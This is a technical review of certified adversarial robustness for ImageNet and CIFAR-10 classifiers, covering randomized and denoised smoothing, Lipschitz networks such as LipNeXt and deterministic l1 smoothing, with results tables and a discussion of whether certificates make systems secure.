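Smoothing on ImageNet has improved since 2019 mostly because of better base classifiers, while the certificate itself has hardly changed. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 37% at 1.0 (σ = 0.5), 19% at 2.0 (σ = 1) and 12% at 3.0 (σ = 1), using the best σ for each radius. In the first three cases the radius is twice σ, so, ignoring sampling error, an image is certified if the base classifier f labels at least 97.7% of its noisy copies correctly. A radius of 3.0 at σ = 1 requires 99.87%.

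### Training against attacks

Salman and colleagues raised these shares with adversarial training. For each training image, they searched for a small perturbation that lowered the smoothed classifier's score for the correct label, then trained f on noisy copies of the altered image.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares the published results. At σ = 1, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 44% to 42% but raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 19% to 28%, because the classifier recognised images much more consistently under noise.

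### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of the classifier. The two together act as f, so the Gaussian theorem applies unchanged, and the classifier can be one trained only on clean photographs. The first version, from 2020, certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramer and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71.1% by using a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as the denoiser.

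A diffusion model learns from mixtures of an image x and standard Gaussian noise ε,

√a·x + √(1 − a)·ε,

where a ranges from almost 1 (nearly clean) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). Its task is to predict ε. Dividing the mixture by √a gives x plus noise of standard deviation √((1 − a)/a). The designer picks the a for which this equals σ, multiplies the noisy copy by √a, runs the model once and subtracts the predicted noise ε̂. After rescaling, the classifier receives

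x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the predicted noise therefore reaches the classifier multiplied by σ.

Diffusion models usually remove noise in many small steps, but that takes longer and lets errors build up. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, compared one-step and multi-step denoising with the same classifier. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 61.0% with one step and 57.0% with a multi-step method. Taking a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy raised the multi-step figure to 64.6%, but certifying one image then took 52 minutes.

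Carlini and colleagues' classifier has 305 million parameters and labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. At σ = 1, the full pipeline labels 60% of images correctly and certifies 29.5% at radius 2.0. About half of the images it labels correctly are therefore certified at that radius, compared with two thirds under adversarial training. The denoiser thus helped f label more images correctly, while adversarial training made f more consistent on images it already labelled correctly.

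### Learning from the denoiser's mistakes

Under heavy noise, a denoiser sometimes adds features of the wrong class, which Carlini and colleagues call hallucination. Fine-tuning the classifier on every denoised image trains it to give the original label to images that no longer show the original object. Jang and colleagues therefore fine-tune only on denoised images that the classifier still labels correctly. They add adversarial training, but only for photographs whose denoised copies are all labeled correctly. Without that restriction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 fell from 48% to 11%. On ImageNet, they changed only 0.9 million of the classifier's 87 million parameters. At σ = 1, their accuracy on unaltered images (66.2%) and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 (39.4%) were both higher than Carlini and colleagues'.

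In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adjust random noise in the direction that most confuses the classifier after denoising, then train the classifier on the denoised images. This raised certified accuracy at radius 3.0 to 29%, compared with 22% for ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images. They do not filter out hallucinated images. Their method may avoid the collapse because it alters the noise before denoising, so the classifier still trains on genuine outputs of the denoiser, whereas Jang and colleagues alter the denoised image itself.

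Lei and colleagues don't use a separate denoiser. They first train their network to produce matching representations for two copies of a photograph with slightly different amounts of the same noise, and different representations for different photographs. Training across noise levels links heavily noisy copies to the clean original. They then train the network to predict the labels at each σ. Their largest model takes 1 minute 41 seconds for 100,000 samples, while their version of Carlini and colleagues' pipeline takes 3 minutes 52 seconds for 10,000.

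### Results by radius

The table gives certified accuracy at six ℓ2 radii, all at α = 0.001. The last row converts each radius to the largest change, in brightness levels, that can be made to every coordinate at once within that radius.

| Work | Pre-training | n | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | None | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
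| Carlini and colleagues | Extra images | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | – | – |
| Jang and colleagues | 2 billion captioned images | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% | – |
| Lei and colleagues | ImageNet only | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Pre-trained BEiT-v2 classifier | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |
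| *ℓ∞ equivalent, in levels* | | | | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.64 | 1.97 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they used 100 test images, so each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The correction for false certificates is also larger, at 3.6 points for 100 images compared with about one point for 500. Their lead over Jang and colleagues at radius 1.0 could easily be due to chance, while their ten-point lead at radius 1.5 is about two standard errors.

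Lei and colleagues' model does better than Carlini and colleagues' original diffusion-based pipeline at radii 1.5 and 2.0, but worse at 0.5 and 1.0. Lei and colleagues present their model as better than diffusion-based methods because they compared it with a version of that pipeline that used a smaller classifier. Their result is still notable because they used no images from outside ImageNet.

Each entry in the table uses the best σ for its radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. Jang and colleagues' 71.9% at radius 0.5 comes from a classifier that gets 81.1% of unaltered images right, and their 39.4% at radius 2.0 comes from one that gets 66.2% right. A designer has to choose one of them or accept the compromises of a variable σ.

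More samples would change most of these figures very little. When Lei and colleagues increased n from 10,000 to 100,000 for their smaller model, certified accuracy rose by at most one point at any radius up to 2.5. Radius 3.0 is different because it is close to 3.20, the sampling limit for 10,000 samples at σ = 1. To be certified at radius 3.0, an image can have at most three noisy samples classified differently from the rest when n is 10,000, but about a hundred when n is 100,000. An image on which f has an error rate of seven in 10,000 would usually fail with the smaller sample and pass with the larger one.

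### How much of the dimension gap remains?

An ℓ∞ guarantee of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 3 on ImageNet but under 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images on ImageNet at radius 3 and 43% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29% and 62.8% at the same radii, raising the ImageNet share from just over a quarter of the CIFAR-10 share to almost half.

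However, the largest certified change has not grown. No paper in the table uses a σ above 1, so the sampling limit still keeps every certificate below a change of about 2.5 brightness levels to every coordinate. Better training cannot raise that limit.

### Certificates from a single run

Some networks need no noise or samples because their design limits how fast their scores can change. Suppose a two-label network outputs one score, h(x), which is positive for label A and negative for B, and the score changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. An attacker has to bring the score to zero to change the label, so the label is safe within a radius of

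|h(x)|/L.

With more than two labels, the designer applies the same rule to the difference between A's score and each other label's score, then takes the smallest radius. The certificate takes one run of the network and has no failure probability or sampling limit.

The Gaussian certificate is closely related. Cohen and colleagues note that, for any f, Φ⁻¹ of a label's share of the vote changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. For label A, this value starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and reaches zero when A's share is one half, so the radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Smoothing needs samples because it produces this slow-changing function by averaging.

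The difficulty for a Lipschitz network is finding a small enough L. The simplest valid bound multiplies the limits of all the layers. If each limit is 10% too high in a 50-layer network, L comes out 117 times too large. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which don't change a vector's length, so that each layer's limit is exactly 1.

### Two billion parameters without convolutions

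*LipNeXt*, from January 2026, scales this approach to networks of one and two billion parameters. Most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

One obstacle to building larger networks was keeping their matrices orthogonal during training, since an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by exp(A), which is always orthogonal when Aᵀ = −A. Computing exp(A) exactly takes a lot of computation, but large networks train in small steps, so A is small and I + A + A²/2 is usually a close enough approximation. LipNeXt adds one or two more terms when A is larger. Small errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the training data LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

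The other obstacle was combining information from neighbouring pixels. Most image networks use convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. *LipNeXt* states that a convolution on one channel, with wrap-around at the image's edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. (The published proof skips a step, and the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 are a counterexample on an image three pixels wide. The statement does hold for a k-by-k convolution if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels in each direction.)

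LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, split equally among up, down, left and right, and leaves the rest in place. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after the shift. The block then takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which never increases the distance between two inputs. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

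On ImageNet, the designers trained separate networks for two radii. At radius 1.0, the two-billion-parameter version certifies 22.4% of images and labels 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. At radius 36/255 (about 0.14), it certifies 41.2% and labels 57.0% correctly. The best earlier Lipschitz networks in the comparison certified 14.2% at radius 1.0 and, using synthetic training images, 40.7% at radius 36/255. Doubling the parameters from one to two billion still improved performance by 1.3 points at radius 1.0.

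Smoothing does better on ImageNet at both radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' much smaller network certified 37% at radius 1.0 and 49% at radius 0.5, so its certified accuracy at 0.14 must be at least 49%. The results are closer on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and synthetic training data certifies 81.7% at radius 0.14, where the certified accuracy of Jang and colleagues' smoothed classifier must lie between 80.3% and 88.7%. LipNeXt certifies only 55.8% at radius 0.42, while Jang and colleagues' classifier certifies 68% at the larger radius of 0.5.

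Lipschitz networks take less computation to certify an image than smoothing does. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 50,000 runs, half as many as smoothing needs for one image at n = 100,000, although each run uses a far larger network. The certificates also have no sampling error, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic and exactly orthogonal matrices, which a computer can only approximate. They are still ℓ2 certificates, so a radius of 1.0 covers a change of only 0.66 of a level to every coordinate.

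*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines Lipschitz layers with random noise inside the network. It reports 55.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 41.1% at 1.0 and 24.8% at 2.0, but its proof has a serious gap. Each block may double the distance between two inputs, yet the paper claims that a whole stack of blocks at most doubles it. These limits multiply, so ten blocks could stretch a distance 1,024 times, and the true certified radii could be far smaller. The paper's comparison also lists 0% certified accuracy for ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

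### A finite set of noise values for ℓ1

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) keeps the vote but removes the sampling. For a width w and an offset s between 0 and w, the method cuts the brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 1, at s, s + w, s + 2w and so on. It then replaces each coordinate with the midpoint of the piece it falls in.

If s is random, changing a coordinate by t affects its replacement only when a cut lies between the old and new values, which has probability at most t/w. By the union bound, the probability that any replacement changes is at most

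(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|)/w = ‖δ‖₁/w.

Otherwise f receives exactly the same input before and after the attack. Label A's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most ‖δ‖₁/w, and the label is safe as long as

‖δ‖₁ < w(p_A − ½).

Uniform noise gives this same radius but needs an independent draw for every coordinate. The union bound holds no matter how the offsets depend on each other, so a single number s can determine them all, with a fixed shift added for each coordinate. Image files store 256 brightness levels, so only 255w values of s give different results. Running f once for each value gives p_A exactly and takes 510 runs when w = 2. The guarantee covers altered images that use the same 256 levels.

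A unanimous vote certifies a radius of w/2, so a radius of R takes at least 510R runs. This number grows in proportion to the radius, whereas the number of samples needed for Gaussian smoothing at a fixed σ grows exponentially with the radius squared. In exchange, the input to f loses detail. With w = 8, a cut falls between 0 and 1 for only about one coordinate in eight, and f receives all the others as mid-grey.

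The formula contains no d because the union bound adds up the changes to all coordinates, and an ℓ1 limit caps that sum. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker can change all of them. Changing every coordinate of an ImageNet image by one level has an ℓ1 size of 590, so w would have to be above 1,180. Each run would then give f only about 130 of the 150,528 coordinates.

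### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Jang and colleagues' 60.1% at radius 1.0 means that their classifier would still label at least about 60% of the test images correctly under any attack that alters each image by up to 1.0. Its accuracy under the best possible attack lies between 60.1% and the 77.0% it achieves on unaltered images.

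A certificate for a single new image can still cover a wrong label or an image that an attacker has already altered, and Cullen and colleagues argue that this undermines its security value. They think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information current methods give a user. They warn of "security theater", in which users drop other protections because of words such as "guarantee". They also point out that certificates can show an attacker which distances are not worth searching.

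A certificate can limit what an attack achieves without detecting the attack. Suppose a system receives an altered image and certifies it at radius R. If the attacker moved the image by less than R, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. The label may still be wrong, but not because of the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within the certified limit can't change the prediction. Smoothing already assumes that attackers know the network's weights, and anyone with the weights can compute the certificates, so keeping certificates private matters only against attackers without access to the model.

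Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think complacency is likely enough to cancel the benefit. They cite no studies of how people use certified systems, and they call for research like the existing work on users' expectations of differential privacy.

Their point about the choice of norm is harder to answer, because real attackers need not keep their changes small in ℓ2 distance. For example, nobody would notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, the shift is an ℓ2 change of about 19, more than six times the largest radius in the table.
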